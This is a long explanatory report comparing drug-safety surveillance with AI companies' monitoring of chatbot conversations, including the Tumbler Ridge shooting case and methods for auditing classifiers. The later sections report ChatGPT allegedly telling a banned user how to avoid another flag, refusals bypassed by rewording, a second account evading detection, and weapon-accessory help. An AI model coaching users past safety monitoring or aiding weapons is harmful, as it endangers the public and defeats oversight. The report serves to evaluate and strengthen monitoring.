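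Researchers can estimate this kind of error with negative controls, which are drugs known not to cause the harm being studied. *A curated and standardized adverse drug event resource* explains that a sound method should find no effect for these drugs, so any effect it does find indicates how far its other results may be off. Martijn Schuemie and colleagues applied three published study designs to negative controls and found that most would show a significant effect where there was none. They estimated that at least 54% of the significant findings in the literature they examined would no longer be significant after correction.

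Vaccines raise the same difficulty. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data* tried 25 variants of the standard methods on four US databases and produced almost 1.4 million estimates. Most variants gave too many false signals. Correcting the results with negative controls reduced these but often made real harms harder to detect. Few independent tests of this kind exist. The review *Methods for drug safety signal detection* found 25 papers that measured performance, and 15 used datasets from the same three projects.

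### What Sentinel has settled

Sentinel's results are modest for its size. The Sentinel Operations Center counts 86 studies from 2022 to 2024, which contributed to four label changes and one product withdrawal. In 17 of them, the FDA concluded that it didn't need to act. Others informed decisions about new drugs or tracked how doctors were using existing ones.

From 2016 to 2024, the FDA disclosed 119 drug studies using Sentinel's main system and completed 87 of them. Ten informed label changes and 27 provided reassurance. Over the same years, the agency judged the system insufficient for more than half of the safety concerns the FDA considered.

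Reassuring findings can still be useful, because they can lead regulators to remove a precaution that keeps people from treatment. Doctors used to have to document regular blood tests for patients taking clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can destroy white blood cells, before a pharmacy could supply it. Sentinel analyses showed how often patients had the tests and how often the blood disorder occurred. An advisory committee that saw these and other data voted 14 to 1 that the documentation wasn't necessary for safe use, and the FDA ended the requirement in June 2025.

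Sentinel has been much less successful at finding harms nobody suspected. Since 2022 the FDA has used software called TreeScan, which searches thousands of diagnoses for any that are unusually common after people start a drug. For the diabetes drug semaglutide, it flagged nausea, diarrhoea and weight loss, all of which doctors already knew about. Alerts for the migraine drug erenumab included COVID-19. By the end of 2024, two alerts had seemed serious enough for a formal investigation, and the FDA closed both investigations at the first stage.

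Starting from a report of harm and using records to measure how often it occurs has been more productive. FDA staff came across a published case of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low on nadolol, a beta-blocker. They then used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar fell this way. The results, together with other reports and poison-centre data, led to new warnings for the whole class of drugs. In another case, from an FDA list of label changes, the agency relied partly on insurance claims when it required a warning about Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, for the shingles vaccine Shingrix in March 2021.

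It is hard to tell whether all this has made regulators faster. The 2007 law that led to Sentinel also gave the FDA stronger powers over drugs already on sale. A study of 560 drugs, reported by the US managed care journal AJMC, found no statistically significant change in the time to the first safety action after the law. It estimated that the time fell by 60%, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no change. Among the 91 drugs with an action in their first five years, the median time fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. That comparison leaves out drugs whose problems surfaced later, and it is unclear how much of the change was due to Sentinel.

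### The rotavirus vaccine

The quickest well-known success of spontaneous reporting involved very few reports. On 31 August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it, compared with one of 4,633 infants given a placebo. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the label mentioned the condition and officials watched for it.

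By 7 July 1999, the vaccine-reporting system VAERS had received 15 reports, and infants had received an estimated 1.5 million doses. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used hospital records from New York State, which showed how common the condition was without the vaccine, to calculate that 14 to 16 infants would develop it by chance in the week after a dose. They had reports of 11 cases in that week among infants vaccinated before June. If they had taken the reports at face value, they would have concluded that there was no excess.

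But the officials assumed that many cases had gone unreported, and the timing was suspicious. Of the 15 infants, 13 had fallen ill after their first dose and 12 within a week of a dose. Early figures from Kaiser Permanente in Northern California and from Minnesota also suggested a link to the vaccine, though they were based on a handful of cases. On 16 July, less than 11 months after the vaccine was licensed, the CDC advised doctors to suspend its use. The manufacturer withdrew it in October.

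Researchers then used records to measure the risk. Trudy Murphy and colleagues compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 who had not, in 19 states. The odds of intussusception were about 22 times higher between 3 and 14 days after the first dose, and the team estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. Piotr Kramarz and colleagues searched the records of 463,277 children in ten managed-care organisations and estimated about one extra case for every 11,000 vaccinated. A later comparison of sources suggested that VAERS had received just under half of the cases, a high share for such a system, probably partly because of the publicity.

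Privacy didn't delay this decision. Investigators could check the infants' hospital records, and they knew roughly the number of doses and the normal rate of the illness. Officials allowed for the under-reporting that hid the excess cases, and they acted within weeks.

Acting fast on thin evidence also did harm. Rotavirus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year, mostly in poor countries, where the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed a risk of one in 10,000. The manufacturers of the next two vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants to rule out a similar risk, and those vaccines didn't reach most countries until 2006 or later.

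### Rofecoxib

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, caused far more harm and stayed on sale for more than five years. The FDA approved it in May 1999 as a drug for arthritis that was easier on the stomach than older painkillers. In a trial called VIGOR, which Merck published in November 2000, about 8,000 patients took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older drug. Twenty patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. (The published paper left out three of the 20.)

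The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck argued that naproxen prevented them. The FDA held a public meeting on the question in February 2001, and the drug's label carried a warning from April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after another trial found 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among 1,287 patients on rofecoxib and 26 among 1,299 on placebo.

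Spontaneous reports were of little use here. Many people who take arthritis drugs are old enough to be at risk of a heart attack anyway, so a doctor whose 68-year-old patient has one has no particular reason to suspect the painkiller. A heart attack after a year on a painkiller stands out less than intussusception within a week of a vaccination.

Linked records could supply the missing comparison. Kaiser Permanente both insures and treats its members, so it has records of what they were prescribed and when they went to hospital. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues studied 1.4 million Kaiser members in California who had used painkillers of this general type between 1999 and 2001, and used state death records to find those who had died suddenly at home. They identified 8,143 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, and matched each case with up to four similar members who had had neither.

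The odds of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death were 59% higher with rofecoxib than with celecoxib, a similar drug. At high doses of rofecoxib, they were about 3.6 times as high. There was no sign that naproxen was protective. Even in this huge database, only 68 of the 8,143 cases involved people who were taking rofecoxib at the time, and only ten of those involved a high dose, so the true figure for high doses could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 10 times. By combining the trials' results with Kaiser's rates of heart disease, the team estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US.

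The data ended in 2001, but these results weren't published in full until January 2005, after the drug had left the market. Privacy rules don't appear to have caused the delay. Kaiser already had the records, and hospitals didn't have to comply with HIPAA's Privacy Rule until April 2003. Adverse event reports couldn't settle whether the drug caused harm because they didn't show how many people had taken it, but the VIGOR trial had that number and had already found signs of harm in 2000.

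Most of the delay came from slow decisions. Peter Jüni and colleagues later pooled the randomised trials and concluded that, by the end of 2000, the trials already showed about twice as many heart attacks with rofecoxib. Merck disputed the analysis. At the time, the FDA could not order a new warning and had to negotiate the wording with the company. Congress changed this in 2007.

A routine search of records might have helped somewhat. Jeffrey Brown and colleagues tested this in 2007 by feeding old data from nine US health plans into a statistical test month by month, as if it were arriving in real time. They found signals for four of five known harms, including rofecoxib's, and none for two harmless drug-event pairs. The signals took between 13 and 39 months to appear. The rofecoxib signal would have come years before the drug was withdrawn, but not before the VIGOR trial's results.

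### What consent rules cost

Neither case shows that privacy rules hid a harm. The evidence that such rules can hide harms comes from studies of which people are left out of the data when researchers need consent to use records.

The Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network first asked patients for written consent. Jack Tu and colleagues reported in 2004 that about half of patients took part in the second phase, and that 6.9% of participants died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of the rest. Nurses often couldn't ask for consent because the patient was unconscious, had died or had gone home. A study of stroke drugs that included only patients who consented would have missed most of the deaths. *Ethical issues in implementation research* notes that seeking consent used a quarter of the budget. The registry later stopped requiring consent and used de-identified data under a waiver.

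*Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap among 2,202 US men having a first prostate biopsy. The researchers had a waiver to review the men's charts, and the hospital had also asked them to join a second study that needed written consent. Of the 1,238 who agreed, 58% had cancer, compared with 69% of the 964 who didn't. The paper's main result, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.41, is hard to reconcile with its separate results for Black patients (0.78) and other patients (0.53), so the raw percentages are a safer guide. The second study also asked for blood and long questionnaires, and some men who refused those might have let researchers read their charts.

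*A Randomised Controlled Trial of Consent Procedures* concludes that researchers can't adjust for the bias because its direction differs from study to study. In the US study, older men were less likely to consent. In *REPRESENT*, which covers more than 40,000 patients admitted to hospital in Switzerland in one year, the 36% who gave general consent to research were older and richer than the others. They were also more likely to have cancer or heart disease and less likely to have dementia or a drug problem.

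Patients missing from the data don't always distort a drug-safety result. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, simulated ten million patients in whom anxiety and a rare cancer had no connection. The estimate stayed correct, though less precise, when only one of the two conditions affected who opted out, but a false link could appear when both did. For a drug, the danger is that both the people who take it and the people it harms are unusually likely to be missing, which is plausible for psychiatric drugs and suicide.

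Roberta Ness surveyed 1,527 US epidemiologists for a 2007 paper, and about two thirds said that the HIPAA Privacy Rule had made research considerably harder. Only about a quarter thought it had done much for patients' privacy. These are the opinions of people whose work the rule burdens, and those with complaints were probably more likely to respond.

Before the rule took effect, staff at a Michigan registry of patients with acute heart disease asked by telephone for consent to follow-up, and 96% of patients agreed. Afterwards the registry posted out a written consent form, and only 34% returned it. The change in method probably accounts for much of the fall, since people often ignore letters, but the registry made that change to comply with the rule.

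No trial has compared privacy arrangements by how much harm they detect. The randomised trials compare ways of asking people to take part and record who does. *Ethical issues in implementation research* describes one in which researchers invited people with angina to a clinic. 38% came when they had to opt in and 50% came when they had to opt out, and those who came under opt-out were in poorer health. A trial that compared detection would have to follow populations of millions under each arrangement, because the harms are rare. Researchers can therefore only infer from missing people and biased samples that requiring consent leaves harm undetected, and nobody has estimated how many injuries or deaths this involves.

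### Opt-outs in England, and trust

England's national opt-out excludes far fewer people than asking every patient to opt in. The opt-out rate was 2.8% in December 2018, according to *National data opt out programme*. In some GP practices every patient was opted out, which suggests that doctors had sometimes made the choice for them.

Tazare's team found that 1.34 million people opted out in one month after the government announced its 2021 plan for GP data, raising the opt-out rate from 2.77% to 4.97%. By the end of June 2021, the rate was 5.5% among women and 4.4% among men. It had more than doubled to 6.0% among people in their forties, and was 1.4% among children under ten. Local rates ranged from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham, with no clear relation to poverty.

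If 5% of people opt out at random, a study's ability to detect harm falls only slightly. In one research team's example, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a rare cancer would still have a 78% chance, and a 71% chance if a fifth of the population opted out. Bias is a bigger worry, because researchers can't examine the records of people who have opted out and so can't tell how their illnesses or medicines differ from those of the people who remain.

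Distrust can contribute to such figures, which researchers sometimes present as the result of giving patients a choice. England had the same opt-out in April 2021 as in June, but by June many people had heard about a plan they didn't trust. Using records without asking can therefore also reduce the data available. In the focus groups behind *Let's get the best quality research we can*, everyone said they would agree to a review of their records if asked. When researchers proposed to go ahead without asking, opinion split evenly between those who accepted it for the greater good and those who thought people should at least be told.

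Opt-out statistics don't include information that patients withhold from the people treating them. In a US survey that Israel Agaku and colleagues analysed in 2014, about one adult in eight said they had kept something from a doctor or nurse because of worries about privacy or security.

Trust may also be slow to return. After the government paused its plan, most people who had opted out stayed out. The opt-out rate was 5.39% that November and 5.40% in January 2024.

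## What AI monitoring has caught and missed

Thorough searches of hospital charts give drug regulators a rough idea of how much they miss. Nobody has published a comparable search of chatbot conversations. AI companies have instead published estimates of how often troubling conversations occur, and accounts of people they caught misusing their models. Lawsuits and journalists have uncovered some monitoring failures, and the best documented one preceded a school shooting in Canada.

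### How common troubling conversations are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

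OpenAI didn't publish a false-positive rate, which matters a lot when the harm is this rare. If the software wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, two thirds of the 0.15% flagged would be people with no suicidal plans. The company warned that small differences in how it measures such conversations could change the numbers significantly.

It did publish how often clinicians agreed with each other, which was 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging whether the model's answers were acceptable, not whether a user was ill, so their agreement doesn't measure the accuracy of the estimates. If about half the answers were acceptable, two clinicians would have agreed 50% of the time by chance.

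The estimates also have to be compared with a background rate. In a 2023 US government survey, 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. A weekly rate of 0.15% might mean that ChatGPT attracts people in crisis or makes their crises worse, or only that very many people use it.

Anthropic looked for a broader problem in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that a neighbour is spying on them, or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged. A model labelled the conversations, and the team checked its labels against human labels.

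| Measurement | Rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | No false-positive rate or sensitivity published |
| OpenAI: suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users | The same |
| Anthropic: severe potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | Labels checked against people's; effect on the user mostly unknown |
| Anthropic: severe potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 2,100 conversations | The same |
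| Anthropic: severe potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 conversations | The same |

The two companies' rates can't be compared, because one counts people and the other counts conversations. Anthropic's rates also measure only the potential for distortion. A few users wrote that they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, but most conversations end before anyone could know whether distortion occurred. Users gave potentially distorting conversations a thumbs-up more often than others, so a company that relied on satisfaction ratings would miss this problem or even make it worse.

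Tamkin's team at Anthropic also compared the groups of conversations that Clio rated as concerning with the flags from the company's existing misuse classifiers. The two methods broadly agreed, but the classifiers sometimes missed harmful content when a user asked for a translation. They also wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs, because these contain personal details, and combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. Comparing the methods is useful for finding mistakes, but it can't measure the sensitivity of either one, since both may miss the same conversations.

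### What the threat reports reveal

Both companies publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Such a count is hard to interpret because outsiders don't know how many networks went unnoticed. Sidhu and colleagues also list as an open problem whether to count repeats of the same failure as one incident or many.

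The reports describe what the attackers did in far more detail than how the company noticed them, presumably because other attackers also read the reports. According to Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign, the company detected suspicious activity in mid-September, and its investigators then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banning accounts as they identified them. The attackers had split their work into innocent-looking tasks, so the investigators needed the stored conversations and time to read them.

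In another 2025 case, an extortionist used Claude's coding agent against at least 17 organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts and then built a classifier for that pattern. According to a report from April 2025, Clio and hierarchical summarisation helped to find patterns of misuse. In hierarchical summarisation, a model summarises single exchanges and then summarises the summaries. Leads can also come from outside the company. When OpenAI banned accounts behind an Iranian influence operation in August 2024, its investigation drew on information Microsoft had published.

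These cases support Anthropic's argument for storing and linking conversations. But the companies chose which cases to publish, and for part of this period Anthropic was trying to persuade customers to accept retention. A campaign that investigators uncovered by linking sessions shows that linking can work. To know how much it adds, we would also need to know how many attackers single-request classifiers had already stopped and how many got past both methods.

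### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot dead her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed a teacher's aide and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at the local secondary school before killing herself (CP24, 2026). About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025. According to a complaint cited in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the reason was "gun violence activity and planning". Human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. Mother Jones (2026) reports that a group of employees debated whether to tell the police, and that company leaders decided the case didn't meet the threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical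 harm. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

The shooter went on using ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning banned users failed to detect. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, says in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company discovered the account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

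The public learned what was in the accounts in September, when the magazine Mother Jones published an article by Mark Follman, who had read large parts of the chat history. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises his findings. The shooter told ChatGPT about the ban, and it explained the reason and suggested how to avoid another flag. It refused some of her later requests, but she often got an answer by repeating or rewording them.

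The accounts contained discussions of firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killing, and talk of becoming notorious. She had also uploaded images of violence and self-harm. Her last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about earlier shootings. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a further media report, from November, which alleges that the chatbot also helped with weapon accessories.

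Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account. The company declined to answer any of his questions.

### Data or decision

OpenAI's software flagged the first account's conversations and people read them, so detection worked for that account. More access to conversations would not have changed what happened in June 2025.

The two sides disagree about who then decided not to call the police. Thirty complaints filed on 2 September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says that the investigators report to him and that neither the head of global affairs nor public relations played any part in the decision. The wrong people had the final say if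 the complaints are right, while Kwon's account, if true, means the company applied too high a threshold. In either case, the people who decided had enough information to choose differently.

O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible, because someone may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

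She also writes that outside experts began helping with the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that the work started before the shooting. If OpenAI had adopted the looser criteria by then and applied them to accounts it had already banned, it might have referred this one to the police in time. In March, Solomon asked the company to do something similar by reassessing every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*), but no result has been reported.

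The second account is harder to judge. OpenAI found it after the shooter's name became public, so the company presumably held some detail, such as a name or email address, that linked it to her. A company mainly needs such details, rather than more conversations, to recognise a returning user. If OpenAI's software also flagged the new conversations, somebody failed to act a second time. If it didn't, the classifier missed a good deal of talk about mass killing, perhaps because the user had learned how to phrase it.

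A lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, alleges a similar gap between detection and action. His parents say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody stepped in. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The two cases show that a company can read all of a user's messages and still not prevent harm. They can't show how often companies fail to act on a flag, especially since a lawsuit is more likely when the company had a warning.

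It is also unclear whether a report to the RCMP would have prevented the shooting eight months later. The coroner's inquest may help answer that. It will consider how mental health and public safety systems interact with firearms oversight, and how online platforms share information with the police (Lethbridge Herald, 2026). However, the chief coroner can't compel OpenAI, an American company, to take part.

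Other official work has covered only parts of the case. Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) reports that Canada's AI Safety Institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols by April and was preparing a report. In May, four Canadian privacy regulators published findings from a joint investigation of ChatGPT. But the federal privacy commissioner called a company's duty to disclose risks to the authorities "a separate issue", according to paNOW, a Canadian news site.

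### Telling the police more often

DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The company also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* adds that OpenAI agreed to look into including Canadian privacy, mental-health and police experts in reviews of high-risk cases, and to report on its new systems for recognising repeat offenders.

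British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national minimum threshold for reporting because he doesn't trust companies to set their own. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, also sees a gap in the law, which leaves each company to decide for itself when to report. But Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, would rather have companies disclose more about how they handle such cases than report more users (*More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, 2026).

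The main privacy objection is that a lower threshold would send the police to many people who pose no danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that looser criteria lead a company to report 2,000 people a year, and that five of them would otherwise have attacked someone. The police would also investigate the other 1,995, who were writing fiction, venting or describing thoughts they would never act on. A visit from armed officers can cause serious harm, especially to someone in a mental-health crisis. People who hear about such visits may stop telling the chatbot about violent thoughts, which perhaps removes a chance to calm them down.

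This is a good argument against reporting every violent conversation, but a weaker one against reporting the account in Tumbler Ridge, which employees had read and found alarming enough to debate. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, but might refer imminent threats to others.

A company that reports users to the police could also publish how many accounts its reviewers considered for referral, how many they referred, and how many of those the police took seriously. Without these numbers, a legislator setting a threshold for reporting would have to guess how many of the people reported under it are dangerous. O'Leary's letter promises to work on transparency about referrals.

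### How users react

The largest study of users' worries, *Understanding Users’ Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh, 2025), uses about 2.5 million posts written on Reddit's ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and July 2024. A classifier marked 30,240 of them, or 1.2%, as about security or privacy. A language model then sorted these by theme, and a post could have more than one theme.

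| Concern | Share of the security and privacy posts |
|---|---|
| What data the companies collect | 43.7% |
| Security of the platform and connected apps | 28.9% |
| How companies use the data, such as for training | 22.5% |
| Transparency and control | 11.1% |
| Compliance with privacy law | 9.6% |
| How long companies keep the data | 9.5% |

Some people changed their settings or held back personal details. Others thought the convenience was worth the risk, or believed they couldn't avoid sharing data. Concern about sharing data with third parties rose after Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT prompted more posts about data-protection law.

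The 1.2% can't be read as the share of users who worry about privacy, because most posts on the forum are about something else and a person who gave up ChatGPT over privacy is unlikely to be posting there. Some of the 30,240 posts are probably misclassified too, because Ali and colleagues developed the classifier on a set where the topic made up 17% of posts, and it is much rarer on the forum. The bigger limitation for this report is that safety review isn't among the six themes, and the posts predate the arguments about it in 2025 and 2026.

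Whether better protection would make people more willing to share data is a separate question. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe about audits that check whether hiring software discriminates. The audits would use multi-party computation, which splits each person's answer between organisations so that none of them can read it. Suppose someone's ethnic group has the code 3 and the random number is 40. One organisation receives 43 (3 plus 40) and the other −37 (3 minus 40). Neither number alone reveals the code, but their average is 3, and the organisations can calculate hiring rates for each group without combining any individual's two numbers in the open.

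People surveyed by He's team ranked the type of information and the privacy protection near the top of what mattered to them, but the purpose of the audit and the payment mattered more when they had to choose between concrete proposals. They trusted research centres more than companies. Surprisingly, they were more willing to take part when the audit involved more data or wider use of it, perhaps because they thought their data would then do more good.

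Respondents made hypothetical choices about a few facts such as ethnicity, and a year of chatbot conversations reveals much more. The survey still suggests that encryption alone won't persuade people, and that a company asking for conversations should explain what it hopes to find. It also supports having a university or public body run the study.

There seem to be no published figures on how many people have moved to unmonitored models, such as open-weight ones that run on their own computers. The Tumbler Ridge shooter returned to ChatGPT after her ban, but that is one case. A 2016 study by Jonathon Penney suggests that surveillance can change what people look up. He reported that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after June 2013, when news broke of mass surveillance by US intelligence.

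An AI company could run a similar study using aggregate counts. If conversations about violent or suicidal thoughts became rarer just after news of a police referral, while other topics stayed steady, people would probably be holding back or going elsewhere. The counts couldn't distinguish between those two reactions, but a survey of former users might.

### What the published figures leave out

A drug regulator knows how many reports it received but often doesn't know how many people took the drug. An AI company knows how many people used each version of its model on each day. This is a better denominator for harm rates than most drug regulators have, but AI companies publish few rates that use it.

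Companies publish even less about accuracy. Moore's team, which studied 19 users, reported what share of its flags for suicidal thoughts were correct, but OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, published its estimates without that figure. Companies publish data on outcomes even less often. Sidhu and colleagues add that providers may be unable to see some harms with diffuse effects, and then depend on the people affected to report them.

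Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". A regulator or outside auditor could test these systems independently with very little access to users' conversations.

### Planted cases and old cases

The least intrusive way to test monitoring is with invented users, because no real user loses any privacy. Testers write conversations that show a known danger, such as a person who drifts into planning an attack over six weeks, and run them through ordinary accounts without telling the reviewers. If monitoring catches 170 of 200 such accounts, its sensitivity on these cases is 85%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

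Planted cases can test the whole process, not just the classifier. After a ban, the tester could open a second account from the same device and see whether the company notices. Reviewers would also have to decide whether to refer the planted account to the police, and a supervisor who knows about the test would intercept any referral before it reached them. Security agencies already use this kind of test. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers got mock weapons or explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

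The drawback is that invented users behave the way the testers expect. Donated real logs would make better material, and DelusionEval has already turned some into tests for models. The testers would also need to keep writing new cases, because a company that knows the old ones can tune its classifier to catch them.

Auditors can also start from known harms. By Bond's count, people had filed more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms before the September complaints. For each one, an auditor could ask the company whether it had flagged the account, when, and what it did next. If it had flagged 20 of 30, the sensitivity would be about 67%, although with so few cases the true figure could be from 47% to 83%. The estimate would probably also be too high, because lawyers prefer cases with explicit conversations, which are easier to detect. But the audit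 would read only conversations that are already in dispute.

### Reading what the software passed over

Measuring sensitivity among ordinary users takes much more reading, because most of the conversations to check are ones the software didn't flag. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of a million conversations, and reviewers confirm 800 of those flags. They then read 3,000 of the remaining 999,000 at random and find no missed cases. The classifier could still have missed one in every thousand of those 999,000, or about 1,000 cases, so its sensitivity could be as low as 44%. To show that it was at least 90%, the reviewers would have to read about 34,000 unflagged conversations and find no missed cases.

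A second model can reduce this reading by screening a larger sample first and passing on only what looks suspicious. It would help if the model came from another company. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) recommend checking automated judges against human experts and preferably choosing judges from a different model family than the system they assess. Reviewers could also concentrate on conversations that scored just below the flagging threshold, where most of the missed cases probably are. They would still need a smaller random sample of the rest, in case the classifier gives some dangerous conversations very low scores.

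An independent reviewer should also reread a sample of the flags without knowing what the company decided. In the Tumbler Ridge case, this could have alerted someone outside the company to the employees' disagreement. It would also show how often reviewers disagree, which limits how accurate any threshold can be.

Another method, called capture-recapture, estimates the total number of cases from the overlap between two sources. Suppose the classifier finds 60 dangerous delusional spirals, families report 40, and 12 are on both lists. The classifier caught 12 of the families' 40 cases, or 30%. If its 60 cases are also 30% of all cases, the total is about 200. Researchers used this method to estimate under-reporting after RotaShield.

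The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a case no more likely to be on the other. If the most dramatic cases tend to appear on both, the classifier will seem better than it is. The company would also need a way for families to report cases, which would be worth having anyway.

### Linking conversations to what happened next

None of these tests shows whether a flagged person came to harm. Hospitals have begun to record this for their own AI systems. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard record that a hospital creates each time someone uses a medical model. It has nine fields, including the model's version, the input and the output. The hospital can fill in the outcome and any feedback later.

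At the University Hospital of Bern, MedLog recorded warnings from a model that predicts heart, circulation or breathing failure in intensive care. Over 114 days and 212 patients, 16.5% of the alarms sounded in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside. Patients who later deteriorated had about as many of these early alarms as patients who stayed stable, so the hospital stopped sending the early alarms to doctors.

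The records also showed that the model's estimate of a patient's risk fell as the latest laboratory results got older, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Nobody at the bedside could see this failure. A log of alarms alone would not have shown it either, because the failure consisted of alarms that were too weak or never came. The team could detect it only because it knew which patients had deteriorated.

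The hospital had both the model's output and the patient's later condition, while a chatbot's provider has only the conversation. Montgomery-Taylor's team, most of whom work at Google, write that monitoring of health AI should ideally extend to health outcomes, but that organisations keep their data separate and would have to solve privacy and technical problems before linking it. Noori and colleagues suggest recording how strongly each outcome is linked to the model's advice, since the outcome may come long after the advice and have other causes.

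For a chatbot, researchers could start with volunteers who agree to let a public body link their conversations to their medical records in a secure research environment. In the 2023 US survey, about 0.6% of adults said they had attempted suicide in the past year. If 50,000 volunteers resembled the general population, about 300 would attempt suicide in a year. Many attempts never lead to a hospital visit, and people in crisis may be less willing to volunteer, as the sickest patients were in the Canadian stroke registry. But even 100 recorded attempts would let researchers count how many of those people had told the chatbot about their plans and how many the classifier had flagged, and see how the company responded.
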